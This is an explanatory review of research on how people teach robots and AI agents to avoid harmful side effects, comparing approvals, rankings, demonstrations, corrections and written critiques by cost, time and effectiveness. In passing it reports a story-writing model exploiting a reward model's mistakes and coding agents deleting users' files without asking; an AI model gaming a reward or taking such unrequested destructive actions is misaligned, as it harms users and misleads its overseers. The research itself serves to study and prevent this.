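Here p is the share of actions in each category according to the answers, q is the predicted share, and the sum runs over harmless, mild and severe. If p and q are the same, the divergence is 0.

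Suppose the answers show that one of the robot's four moves causes severe damage, so p is 0.75 harmless, 0 mild and 0.25 severe. If a classifier predicts no harm, q is zero for severe damage, and dividing by it makes the divergence infinite, so a program needs to replace zeros with a small number. If q is 0.98 harmless, 0.01 mild and 0.01 severe, the divergence is about 0.60.

Groups with a larger average divergence receive more of the next batch of questions, but each group gets at least one. For example, in a batch of ten, empty floor (average 0) gets one question, vases on carpet (0.3) get three, and vases on hard floor (0.6) get six. The robot therefore asks few questions to confirm that empty floor is safe.

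**Choose a kind of feedback.** For each kind f, the program calculates

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

and requests the kind with the highest score. The first part rewards kinds that are likely to get an answer, cheap and easy for the classifier to learn from. ψ(f) (psi) is the chance that the person answers, C(f) is the price, and V(f) is the average divergence between the answers and the classifier's predictions after retraining. The second part encourages the robot to try kinds it has rarely used. There, t is the number of the current round, n(f) is how many times the person has given that kind of feedback, and ε (epsilon) is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

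**Retrain and repeat.** The classifier learns from the new answers, the program updates the divergences, and the next round begins.

The formula divides by V(f), so it favours kinds of feedback with a low V(f). A low V(f) means that the retrained classifier reproduces the answers well. The division is confusing because the researchers say the method maximises information gain, and later call V(f) itself the information gain. In the 2024 workshop version, Anand and Saisubramanian define information gain as the inverse of the divergence, which explains the division.

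When the program chooses where to ask, high divergence between the answers and the *old* classifier is therefore a reason to ask more there, because the answers gave new information. When it chooses what kind of feedback to request, it instead favours kinds whose answers diverge little from the *retrained* classifier, because the classifier has learned from them.

This method can favor a kind of feedback that teaches the classifier nothing new, because a classifier also reproduces answers well when it could already predict them. If a batch of approvals only confirms that empty floor is safe, V will be close to zero and approvals will get a very high score. V(f) also covers answers of every kind collected so far, so a kind that the robot tries late can score well because of what earlier kinds taught.

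Suppose that, in round 10, the person has given corrections four times and approvals twice, and V is 0.5 for both. If we use the preset prices and natural logarithms and ignore ε, corrections score 0.18 + 0.76 = 0.94 and approvals score 0.11 + 1.07 = 1.18. The robot asks for approvals, which score higher mainly because it has used them less. If V for corrections falls to 0.05, their score rises to 2.51 and the robot asks for corrections instead.

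### How well the adaptive method worked

With a budget of 400, the method reduced the average number of broken vases per run from 7.9 to 0.16 in layouts where the robot could avoid all damage. In box pushing, the average number of harms fell from 19.5 to zero. These figures come from the 2024 workshop version. In both tasks, a robot that knew the true penalties from the start did about as well.

Avoiding harm can make the robot slower. In the outdoor navigation task, Anand, Saisubramanian and three co-authors later reported an average trip cost of 64.8 for the robot they trained, compared with 36.1 for one that ignored damage and 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties. The trained robot's average was about a quarter higher than the fully informed robot's. The researchers say their method did not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

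It is also unclear from the results whether choosing adaptively is better than using the best single kind throughout. In the vase layouts with avoidable damage, corrections with severity gave perfect predictions, while the adaptive method reached 96% accuracy. In box pushing, corrections with severity had an F1 score of 0.89 for severe harm and the adaptive method scored zero, although its robot caused no harm. Mistaking severe harm for mild harm makes little difference when wrapping the box takes one step and even a mild harm carries a penalty of 5.

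The adaptive method consistently matched or beat the other selection methods tested. Those included always choosing the kind of feedback that takes the least effort to give, always choosing the kind most likely to get an answer, and asking about random situations.

### Mixing kinds and choosing their order

Anand and Saisubramanian also tested pairs of feedback types. Approvals and rankings worked much better when the robot also received corrections, but combining plain approvals with approvals that included severity still required many answers.

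The best order of feedback types depended on the task. In the later box-pushing task, giving demonstrations before corrections led to less damage with a smaller budget. In the vase task with unavoidable damage, the robot did better when demonstrations came after corrections. The workshop version found that corrections should come before approvals in box pushing.

When the robot could choose its feedback, it used corrections with severity mainly in early rounds and approvals later. Anand and Saisubramanian explain that a correction covers only situations on the robot's current route, while an approval can concern any action. Corrections can therefore fix the most immediate damage first, and approvals can then check actions the robot might take if its route changed. This order is sensible to test on other agents, but the conflicting results for demonstrations suggest that a developer should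 run a small trial before settling on one.

### What made these tasks easier than real ones

The robot had a faultless annotator and was also given the features that mattered in advance. In the vase task, the clustering program separated vases from empty floor before the annotator answered any questions. The classifier then had only twelve combinations to learn, from three kinds of place and four moves.

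A coding agent has no ready-made feature that identifies files the user will miss. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of lacking such a feature by removing the floor type from the information available to the box-pushing robot, so that bare floor and rug looked the same. The annotator would then approve a push in one place and reject a push elsewhere that looked identical to the robot. The robot became worse at learning which pushes caused damage, whichever kind of feedback it received.

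### A test with people and a robot arm

Anand and colleagues have since tested the adaptive method with 30 people and a physical robot arm, in a study published in February 2026. The arm had to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting objects on a table. Hitting a fragile object counted as mild harm with the toy and severe harm with the box.

Participants gave approvals and rankings on a screen. For demonstrations and corrections, they moved the robot's arm by hand. Each person first practised all four kinds of feedback and rated how much effort each took and how likely they would be to respond. They then trained the robot with four methods, in varying order.

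| How the robot chose its queries | Average penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive method | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Method based on Ghosal and colleagues' estimates of reliability | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive choice of situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive choice of kind, random situations | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Choosing the situations carefully clearly helped, as did using more kinds of feedback than demonstrations alone. The adaptive method and the one based on Ghosal and colleagues' work differed by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The study also had no group that used only corrections, which had done best in simulation, so it cannot show whether adapting is worth the extra complexity when a developer could just ask for corrections.

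The participants' ratings also contradict the budget deductions in the earlier simulation. On a workload scale from 1 to 7, participants gave approvals the lowest average rating, 2.11, and demonstrations the highest, 2.62, whereas the simulation deducted 9 from the robot's budget for an approval and 5 for a demonstration. If the deductions were closer to these ratings, the robot would learn more from approvals on the same budget, and demonstrations would look even less attractive under this labelling rule.

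## How long people take to give each kind of feedback

The people who trained the robot arm rated approvals as the least work and demonstrations as the most, but these ratings can't be converted into hours, which are what a developer pays for. Researchers commonly assume that judging behaviour is quicker than demonstrating it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count this among the advantages of training on human judgments, though they say only that judgments "can be easier to provide than demonstrations". They describe corrections as fairly high-effort and dependent on the annotator's skill. When researchers have timed people, judging has been quicker in some tasks but not in others.

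### A lander game and a captioning task

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested four kinds of feedback with 144 online workers. Half worked with a game in which a lunar lander must land upright between two flags, and the other half captioned photographs. Everyone answered five questions for each kind of feedback.

| Kind | Lander game | Captions |
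|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Approval | Thumbs up or down for a video of one flight | Thumbs up or down for a suggested caption |
| Ranking | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Marking the best part | Select the best stretch of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify the caption |

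In the lander game, ranking took significantly longer than demonstrating, probably because people had to watch two flights to rank them but fly only one to demonstrate. With captions, which are quick to read, there was no significant difference in time between ranking and demonstrating. Approving was also quicker than ranking in the lander game, and participants said it took less mental effort.

Marking the best part of a trajectory was the slowest kind of feedback in both tasks. Participants also found it the most frustrating, the most demanding and the hardest to use, which is a reason to be careful about asking people for it. Koppol and her co-authors call this kind "evaluating", a category that also includes corrections, but participants made no corrections, so the study doesn't show how long those take.

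The study also favours demonstrations because the researchers estimated performance from completion times and participants' confidence, so a flight that ended in a crash could count as a quick and easy answer. Participants were more confident in their demonstrations than in their rankings, but an agent that imitates a crash will crash too, however confident the participant was. The task favours demonstrations as well, because flying a lander with four keys is much easier to learn than operating a robot arm or fixing a program.

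Effort was difficult to measure. While they worked, participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when they are thinking hard. In the captioning task, they reacted fastest while marking, the kind of feedback they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks may have given people more opportunities to respond to the circle.

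### How much people have to read first

People usually have to read or watch something before they can rank or demonstrate. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports this time separately for annotators working on passages from books. They took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then about 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, a demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison took about 4, which is about 40% less.

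The researchers made comparisons cheaper by asking for three per passage, so that people read each passage only once. In general,

time per answer = reading time / answers per reading + time to answer

With three comparisons, this gives 2.5 / 3 + 1.5, or about 2.3 minutes each, close to a third of the time for a demonstration. In practice the annotators were faster, at 1.8 minutes per comparison. For the whole task, which included combining summaries into shorter ones, a demonstration and a set of three comparisons each took 10 to 15 minutes.

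A comparison between two summaries gives less than one bit of information (the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely), while a written summary may give thousands. But the advantage of reinforcement learning from comparisons became clearer when the researchers plotted their results against the time people spent.

Collecting several labels per viewing also saves time with robots. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched two videos side by side and chose the better robot on each of several qualities, some of which they named themselves. They gave labels about 1.85 times as fast as when they gave only one per pair. Someone comparing two runs of the vase robot could say which did less damage and which was faster without watching either run again.

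Ranking saved less time for *WebGPT* (2021), a language model that answers questions using a web browser. Contractors spent about 15 minutes on each demonstration and about 10 on each comparison of two answers. Most of those 10 minutes presumably went on reading and checking, since recording a choice takes seconds. The work was hard enough that most contractors had a degree.

Longer rankings also take more time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed online workers who judged whether words were positive or negative. They also used simulated annotators to estimate how many answers a classifier would need to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

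| Question | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

The full ranking needed the fewest answers, but picking one word out of four took slightly less time overall. Each extra word added about 0.6 seconds to a pick and 4.4 seconds to a ranking, so ranking a long list is a poor use of time unless the order of every item matters.

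The line that people drew under the last positive word helps teach avoidance because it can show that every alternative is harmful, which an ordinary ranking cannot. Ranking four words and drawing the line took people about as long as labeling four words separately would have, so getting the order took almost no extra time. For agent sessions that take minutes to read, drawing a line would add an even smaller share of the total time.

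### Correcting a few words instead of rewriting

A developer who wants a safe answer from a language model can pay someone to correct the model's answer instead of writing a whole one. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for doing this. The annotator reads as far as the first wrong token, which is a word or part of a word, and either chooses a replacement from the model's 20 most probable alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The annotator repeats this until the answer is acceptable.

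Correcting only the first mistake saves people typing, and it also saves them from looking for repeats of the mistake. A model that mistakes a cat for a dog in the first sentence of an image description will probably mention the dog again later. Someone who rewrites the description has to find every mention, but if they correct only the first, the model usually calls the animal a cat when it writes the rest.

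Yang and colleagues compared the tool with two other methods, each in its own widely used program. With the first method, annotators edited the model's answer until it was good enough. With the second, they ranked four answers and recorded whether the best was good enough to train on. Three annotators worked through 21 image-description prompts, and nobody saw the same prompt twice.

| Method | Median time | Mean time | Prompts with a usable answer | Workload (0 to 10) |
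|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 11 of 21 | 5.4 |
| Rewrite one answer | 681 s | 711 s | 21 of 21 | 6.8 |
| Correct and continue | 330 s | 516 s | 21 of 21 | 3.1 |

Ranking was twice as fast as rewriting by the median time, but only about 4% faster by the mean. The median is the time for the middle prompt, so a few very slow prompts hardly change it. Several prompts took very long to rank, because on a hard prompt the annotator had to check four long answers. One annotator complained that ranking "forced me to hold a very long context in mind". A developer pays for the difficult prompts too, so the mean is the figure to use in a budget.

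Only 52% of the 21 rankings contained a usable answer. The rankings took about four hours in total, or nearly 22 minutes per usable answer, compared with about 12 minutes for rewriting and under 9 for correcting.

That comparison undervalues ranking, whose main purpose is to produce preference pairs. Four ranked answers contain six pairs, so each pair took just under two minutes. Correcting produced an average of 7.4 pairs per prompt, or one about every 70 seconds, because the tool keeps each rejected version. Both figures somewhat overstate the methods' efficiency, since pairs from the same prompt overlap and teach less than the same number of separate comparisons would. The ten rankings without a usable answer are a bigger concern for teaching avoidance, because training on their pairs alone will still push the model towards the top-ranked answer.

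The people who built the correction tool also ran the test, and all three annotators worked for their company, although none had helped develop the tool. With only three annotators and 21 prompts, one unusually fast person or one awkward image could noticeably change the averages. Each method also had its own program, so the results don't distinguish the benefit of correcting from the benefit of a better interface. The researchers note that correcting loses its advantage when the model makes many mistakes. It therefore best suits an agent that does its job well and is only occasionally harmful.

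Yang and colleagues' company has used the tool for 1,257 agent sessions, though they did not run a controlled test with agents. The median session took 31 minutes, compared with 1.65 minutes for images. Annotators spent 523.5 hours on the agent sessions and made roughly 10,800 corrections, or about one every three minutes, including reading time. They could make the agent wait for permission before it used one of its own tools, then change the command or reject it with a written explanation. With a coding agent, someone could use this to correct a folder-deleting command before it runs.

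### Explaining the problem in words

People take much longer to explain a judgment than to make one. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 21 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the more harmless one or called it a tie. Each judged 100 pairs, taking an average of 56 seconds per pair. They then watched a replay of their own work and explained their reasoning aloud, which took an average of 308 seconds, about five and a half times as long.

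Those recordings were more thorough than most critiques need to be. The annotators had to explain how they understood the conversation, what they thought of the answers, and why they made their choice. A short critique such as "It deleted files without asking" takes a few seconds to say. The five-minute figure is therefore a better estimate of the time needed for a full explanation than for a short critique.

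Explanations can still save time if a few of them replace many shorter answers. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing.

Participants took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds to describe what they wanted in speech or writing. A full set of pairwise comparisons would have needed 153 answers. The researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, by which time participants had completed about 41 each, or one every 44 seconds. At that rate, the full set would have taken almost two hours. Participants also rated the comparisons as more work than describing what they wanted on every part of the questionnaire.

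The comparison method was a weak baseline because the researchers asked about every possible pair. A program that chose only informative pairs would have needed fewer comparisons, although Shankar and colleagues argue that even this would be too many for people with severe impairments. The 6 minutes also exclude the time a language model took to turn the comments into rules for the robot.

A plain questionnaire was faster than either method, at 4 minutes 10 seconds. People directly stated their preferred speed, distance and number of announcements in each situation. Asking directly works very well when a developer already knows which settings matter, but developers rarely know this for harmful behaviour.

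### Physical effort and mental effort

Some of the work in a demonstration is physical. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare simulated runs of a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. They compared these participants' workload ratings with those of 12 other people in an earlier study, who had given demonstrations by moving a robot's arm by hand. Both groups received explanations of what the robot still needed to learn.

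| Workload score (lower is easier) | Preference queries | Physical demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Ranking was much less physically demanding (p = 0.002), but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant (p = 0.205), and without the physical part the two kinds of feedback scored almost the same. The study therefore offers little evidence that ranking was mentally easier, though with only 12 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The groups also came from separate studies, so some of the gap may be due to differences in the participants or the set-up.

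In the new study, each participant answered some queries that came with an explanation, such as an instruction to concentrate on the distance to the laptop, and some that didn't. The explanations significantly reduced people's workload, and the robot learned more from their answers. A sentence like this takes almost no time to read and could be worth adding to any ranking task if the developer knows which feature the robot is unsure about. However, some participants disliked the explanations because they wanted to weigh all the features at once.

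### When ranking is cheaper than demonstrating

These results show that ranking is not always quicker than giving a demonstration. As a rough test, if one alternative takes r minutes to read or watch and a good demonstration takes d minutes to produce, ranking two alternatives is quicker only when 2r is less than d, ignoring the moment it takes to decide.

Ranking two book summaries is faster than writing one, because a summary takes a minute to read and several to write. For a ten-second run of the vase robot, demonstrating is faster if the person has a joystick and knows how to use it, because steering around the vase takes ten seconds and watching two videos takes twenty. Ranking is faster if the person instead has to push a heavy arm through the movement and start again after every slip.

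With a coding agent, whether demonstrating safe behavior takes longer than comparing two sessions depends on how much the person has to demonstrate. A skilled person could take hours to do the whole programming job safely, while reading two sessions might take four minutes. But if only one command is dangerous, the person can read one session in two minutes, then take a few seconds to change "delete this folder" to "ask the user whether to delete this folder."

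A minute of feedback costs more when it requires more skill. If someone who can operate the robot charges three times as much per hour as an ordinary annotator, a demonstration has to take a third as long as a ranking to cost the same. This matters less for coding agents, because judging whether a command is dangerous takes much of the same knowledge as writing a safe one.

Because the interface also greatly affects how long feedback takes, published times are only a starting point. A developer can time a few dozen answers of each kind on the real task, in the software annotators will use, and compare the mean times. The trial should include some difficult cases, because they took up so much of the ranking time in the image-description test.

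### What a preference pair costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that people took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label each preference pair for language models, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Language models labelled most of the full dataset, which was much larger than the human-labelled part.

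The price was low partly because annotators started with pairs that had a clear right answer and discarded any they could not decide. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. Annotators could use search engines and language models to check facts and code.

A developer teaching an agent to avoid a particular harm will have fewer of these advantages. The unclear cases are often the ones that need a human decision, such as whether a user who asked for a tidy folder would have wanted the old drafts deleted. The developer may also have to pay more. If the five-minute pairs were the ones that cost 70 cents, that is $8.40 an hour, which is unlikely to attract someone who can judge what a command will do to a database. None of these prices includes the time needed to find examples of a rare harm.

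### The strain of reading harmful material

Some AI systems have to learn to avoid threats, abuse or graphic violence, and reading examples of those to label them is more likely to upset annotators than labelling a deleted file. Casper and colleagues note that judging a model's output can be mentally and emotionally demanding, which makes mistakes more likely. They add that annotators paid per item have a reason to cut corners, which is one argument for paying by the hour, as the *WebGPT* team did.

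The published timings mostly leave out the effect of disturbing material on annotators. Yang and colleagues used image descriptions with no offensive or high-risk material. A study by He and colleagues timed judgments about harmlessness, but it removed every pause longer than 30 seconds so that the figures would reflect active work. Its 56-second average therefore excludes, for example, the five minutes an annotator might need after reading something disturbing.

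A developer can budget for some of the costs of strain on annotators. If annotators get ten paid minutes of rest in every hour, each answer costs 20% more than the wages for the time spent answering. Counselling also costs money, as does training replacements for people who leave. These payments cover the developer's costs, but annotators may still be distressed.

The kind of feedback affects how much harmful material people see. Suppose a developer has 1,000 requests and a model that answers each with abuse. Annotators who rank four answers to each request will read 4,000 abusive answers, and if three people check every ranking, the total rises to 12,000 readings. Annotators who approve or reject one answer per request will read at most 1,000, and can stop at the first unacceptable sentence. Those who correct an answer as it appears also avoid reading the rest, because the tool deletes everything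 after the first correction. People who write safe answers from scratch need to read only the requests, although those can be disturbing too. An annotator who writes a detailed critique may have to spend another five minutes thinking about the same abusive answer.

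## What written critiques add to a yes-or-no verdict

Paying an annotator to write a critique is worthwhile only if the agent learns more from it than from a plain "no". Suppose a coding agent runs fifty commands in a session and one of them deletes a user's old drafts. A "no" on the whole session doesn't show which command was the problem, but the critique "It deleted the drafts without asking" does, and it implies that the agent should have asked first. How much of this the agent learns depends on how the developer turns the critique into training data.

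### From a sentence to a preference pair

To do the conversion, the developer shows a language model its original answer and the critique, and asks it to rewrite the answer. In the coding example, the rewritten session would stop before the deletion and ask the user. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. Because the two differ mainly in what the annotator criticised, the pair should be easier to learn from than two separate answers that also differ in length, tone and approach.

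An early version of this method did not use the pairs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote critiques of 100 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A model produced 20 rewrites of each summary, and a program chose the rewrite closest in meaning to the critique. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the chosen rewrites. They also gave several models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, did this with any regularity, and even they got the sentence exactly right less than 40% of the time.

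A year later, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to review 5,000 posts. For each post, the same annotator ranked two summaries, criticised the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary, so the researchers could compare critiques with rankings and demonstrations on the same posts. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones.

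| What the model learned from | Preferred to human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (an existing instruction-following model) | 22.5% |
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Rewrites based on critiques | 31.3% |
| Rewrites based on critiques, plus rankings | 50.8% |

The gap between critiques and demonstrations is small enough to be due to chance. Adding rankings made a much bigger difference but took extra work. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each post. Applying this selection to the existing model, with no critiques, also beat using critiques alone, so critiques worked better as an addition to rankings than as a substitute.

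The rewrites often failed to fix the problem. With the critique, a randomly chosen rewrite fixed the most important problem 50% of the time, compared with 31% when the model tried to improve the summary without it. Having a model choose the best of five rewrites raised the 50% to 57%. In avoidance training, a rewrite that doesn't fix the problem puts a harmful answer into the data as the better one of a pair. Today's models follow instructions much better, but a developer should still have someone approve or reject a sample of the rewrites.

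An agent can also apply a critique too widely. After learning from "It deleted the drafts without asking", a coding agent might start asking permission to delete temporary files it had created itself. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with a method that needs only one sentence from the annotator, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A language model invents requests to which the critique applies, and similar-looking requests to which it doesn't. Where the critique applies, the model being trained rewrites its answer, and the old and new answers form a preference pair. For the other requests, the model is trained to keep its original answers. This method followed critiques about as well as putting them in the model's instructions, and reduced misapplication by 30%.

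### Keeping the critique as text

Developers can also train a model directly on written critiques. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on answers paired with the comments they received. The model learns which kinds of answer attract which kinds of comment, and the developer can then ask it for answers that would attract favourable comments.

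Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead used written assessments to train a reward model. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert, assessing each story in writing and scoring it. When the reward model was trained only on the scores, the story writer began to exploit the reward model's mistakes within 200 training steps of every update. A reward model trained on the same number of full assessments, with both text and scores, was much more resistant to exploitation. Training on the text alone worked just as well.

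This is good evidence that text makes a reward model harder to exploit. That matters for avoidance because an agent may otherwise find harmful behaviour that scores well. But the reward models trained on text also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, which may explain some of the benefit. The method also needs a lot of text, since even the smallest run began with 3,000 assessments, which would take a person 250 hours at five minutes each.

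### Marking the passages that went wrong

A critique becomes more precise when the annotator attaches it to a passage. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read pairs of long answers to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. The list had 19 reasons for disliking a passage, including factual errors, ignored instructions and offensive wording, and annotators could also write their own.

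All this took an average of 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for just choosing the better one. The difference was small mainly because the annotators had to read both answers carefully either way. Ticking boxes while reading also takes far less time than giving full spoken explanations, as annotators did in the study by He and colleagues.

Marking the best part was the slowest kind of feedback in the lander and captioning experiments, but there it was a separate task with its own material to watch or read. Marking adds little time when the person already has to read the whole answer.

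The annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answers, then fixed these passages one at a time, from beginning to end. It has about a twentieth as many parameters as the models that struggled to remove offensive words in 2022. Each fix produced a preference pair: the answer just before the change and the answer just after it. Fixing both original answers, and counting the annotator's choice between them, gave 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 pairs instead of one, or a pair every 44 seconds instead of every 419.

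To test the data, CH-Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama on different sets of pairs, and human judges compared the models' answers to new questions. The researchers report the results as Elo ratings, a scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Imitating the fully rewritten answers | 1377 |
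| Plain choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and the same answer with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
| Original answer and fully rewritten answer | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Every step of the rewriting, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

By these ratings, the best model would win about 73% of comparisons with the one trained on plain choices. The human judges made only 263 comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval for the rating gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. The 2,898 comparisons made by an automated judge gave a gap of 253 points, with a much narrower interval.

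CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support this. Using nearly five times as many step-by-step pairs raised the rating by just 14 points, which corresponds to about 52 wins in 100. Most of the advantage over plain choices therefore came from what the pairs contained. The researchers also attribute the rise from 1612 to 1634 to the extra 9% of annotation time, but both models needed the marked passages. The right comparison is between the models rated 1465 and 1634, since only the second needed the extra time.

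Fixing only the first disliked passage gave a rating of 1525, while the same number of fixes drawn from anywhere in the answers gave 1620. Annotators who have time to mark only one passage should therefore probably choose the worst one rather than the first. In a coding session, the first flaw might be a badly named variable, and the deletion might come forty commands later.

On 100 items that all four annotators labeled, their choices between answers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They hardly ever marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. The researchers don't consider this a problem, because they never asked anyone to mark every flaw, and an annotator might well agree with someone else's marks. But a developer can't treat an unmarked passage as approved. If only one of two annotators marks a deletion, the other may have missed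 it or been more bothered by something else.

These tests measured the overall quality of the answers, not whether the model became less harmful. The researchers also doubt that highlighting passages would suit computer code. For robots, the equivalent is to mark moments in a run. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), simulated annotators ranked two runs of a walking or hopping robot and marked the moments that decided their choice. Training then pushed the reward model to base its scores on those moments, which could speed up learning. With the vase robot, an annotator would mark the collision. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment didn't measure how long marking would take people.

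### Critiques for robots

A robot's movements are numbers, so a language model can't simply rewrite them. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, solve this by representing trajectories and sentences in the same space. They start with pairs of trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A, such as "move faster". Two neural networks turn the trajectories and the sentence into lists of numbers. Training adjusts the networks until the difference between B and A points in the same direction as the sentence, by minimising

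−log sigmoid(sentence · (B − A))

where the dot measures how well the two directions match and the sigmoid function converts the result into a probability.

After this preparation, the robot can interpret a critique of a single trajectory by adding the two lists:

improved trajectory = original trajectory + critique

Suppose the space has only two numbers, for speed and distance from the vase. If the robot's trajectory is (0.6, 0.2) and "keep farther from the vase" is (0, 0.5), the improved trajectory is (0.6, 0.7). The reward model then learns to score the improved trajectory above the original, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The person could have complained about the speed but chose to mention the vase, so the training also treats the trajectory with more distance as better than one with more speed.

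Ten people tried this with a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person critiqued 20 single trajectories and ranked 20 pairs. Half started with critiques and half with rankings. Critiques took 11.3% less time per answer on average, including typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine people were satisfied with the speed of critiques, and only one with the speed of rankings. Eight found rankings convenient, compared with six for critiques. Over the whole session, participants also rated the robot that learned from critiques higher (p < 0.05).

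The time saving would probably disappear if written critiques were compared with yes-or-no verdicts, because a person giving a verdict also watches only one trajectory and doesn't have to type anything.

The preparation took 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, all about speed, distance from the pan or success in picking up the spoon. The robot can't learn from a critique about an object missing from this material, and the method doesn't handle vague warnings such as "Be careful around that stove." This seriously limits its use for teaching avoidance, because the developer has to anticipate a harm before the robot can learn from critiques of it.

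### Verdicts and written feedback compared

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, published in 2026, compared verdicts with written feedback directly. Their participants had 30 minutes to check up to 100 short video clips, each with a one-sentence description. Half of the descriptions were correct, and the rest contained one or more errors. The researchers analysed results from 136 people, after excluding 13 whose average quality score was below 60%. Each person used one of four methods throughout:

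- answering yes or no;
- selecting the wrong words;
- replacing the wrong words;
- writing freely, which could mean correcting, extending or completely rewriting the description.

The free text was often closer to a demonstration than a critique. For example, one description had a person carrying bags of books up the stairs, and the feedback was "Person carries paper towels up the stairs."

Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing freely took much longer, with no significant difference between them over the whole session. These times cover only descriptions that contained errors. When a description is correct, someone using free text only has to confirm it, so the extra writing time matters less when most items are harmless.

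Free text had the highest quality scores overall, and the other three methods did not differ significantly from each other. But the scoring favoured free text. A yes-or-no answer scored either 0 or 1. People who wrote or replaced words got credit for each part of the description they handled correctly, and could score above 1 by adding accurate details.

Quality held up for the first 75 clips and then fell. It fell especially steeply for free text, which had scored highest in each of the first three quarters but dropped below both selecting and replacing words in the last. People writing freely also sped up, and in the last quarter they were significantly faster than people replacing words. This looks like fatigue or boredom, although participants may also have been rushing to finish. They were mostly young adults working for extra credit, and paid professionals might keep going for longer.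 Still, the session lasted no more than half an hour, much shorter than an annotator's working day.

The researchers then used the feedback to train two vision-language models, which take video and text as input, to judge whether a description was accurate.

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
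| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The test is too small to establish that free text adds ten percentage points to a plain verdict, as these figures suggest. It used only ten clips, so ten points equals one clip. Ten single answers can't produce an accuracy of 83.6%, the unrounded figure for replaced words in LLaVA-NeXT-Video, so the researchers probably counted several people's feedback on each clip separately. That gives more test items but no more videos.

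A bigger problem is that the prompts may give away the answer. The standard prompt contains the description, the participant's feedback, and a question about whether the information is accurate. In the yes-or-no example, the feedback line gives the participant's answer as "NO", which is also the correct answer. If the test prompts followed the same format, the model could get the answer right by copying the participant, without looking at the video. The accuracy figures would then mainly measure how well each model interpreted a person's comment, which an agent wouldn't have when deciding whether to delete a folder.

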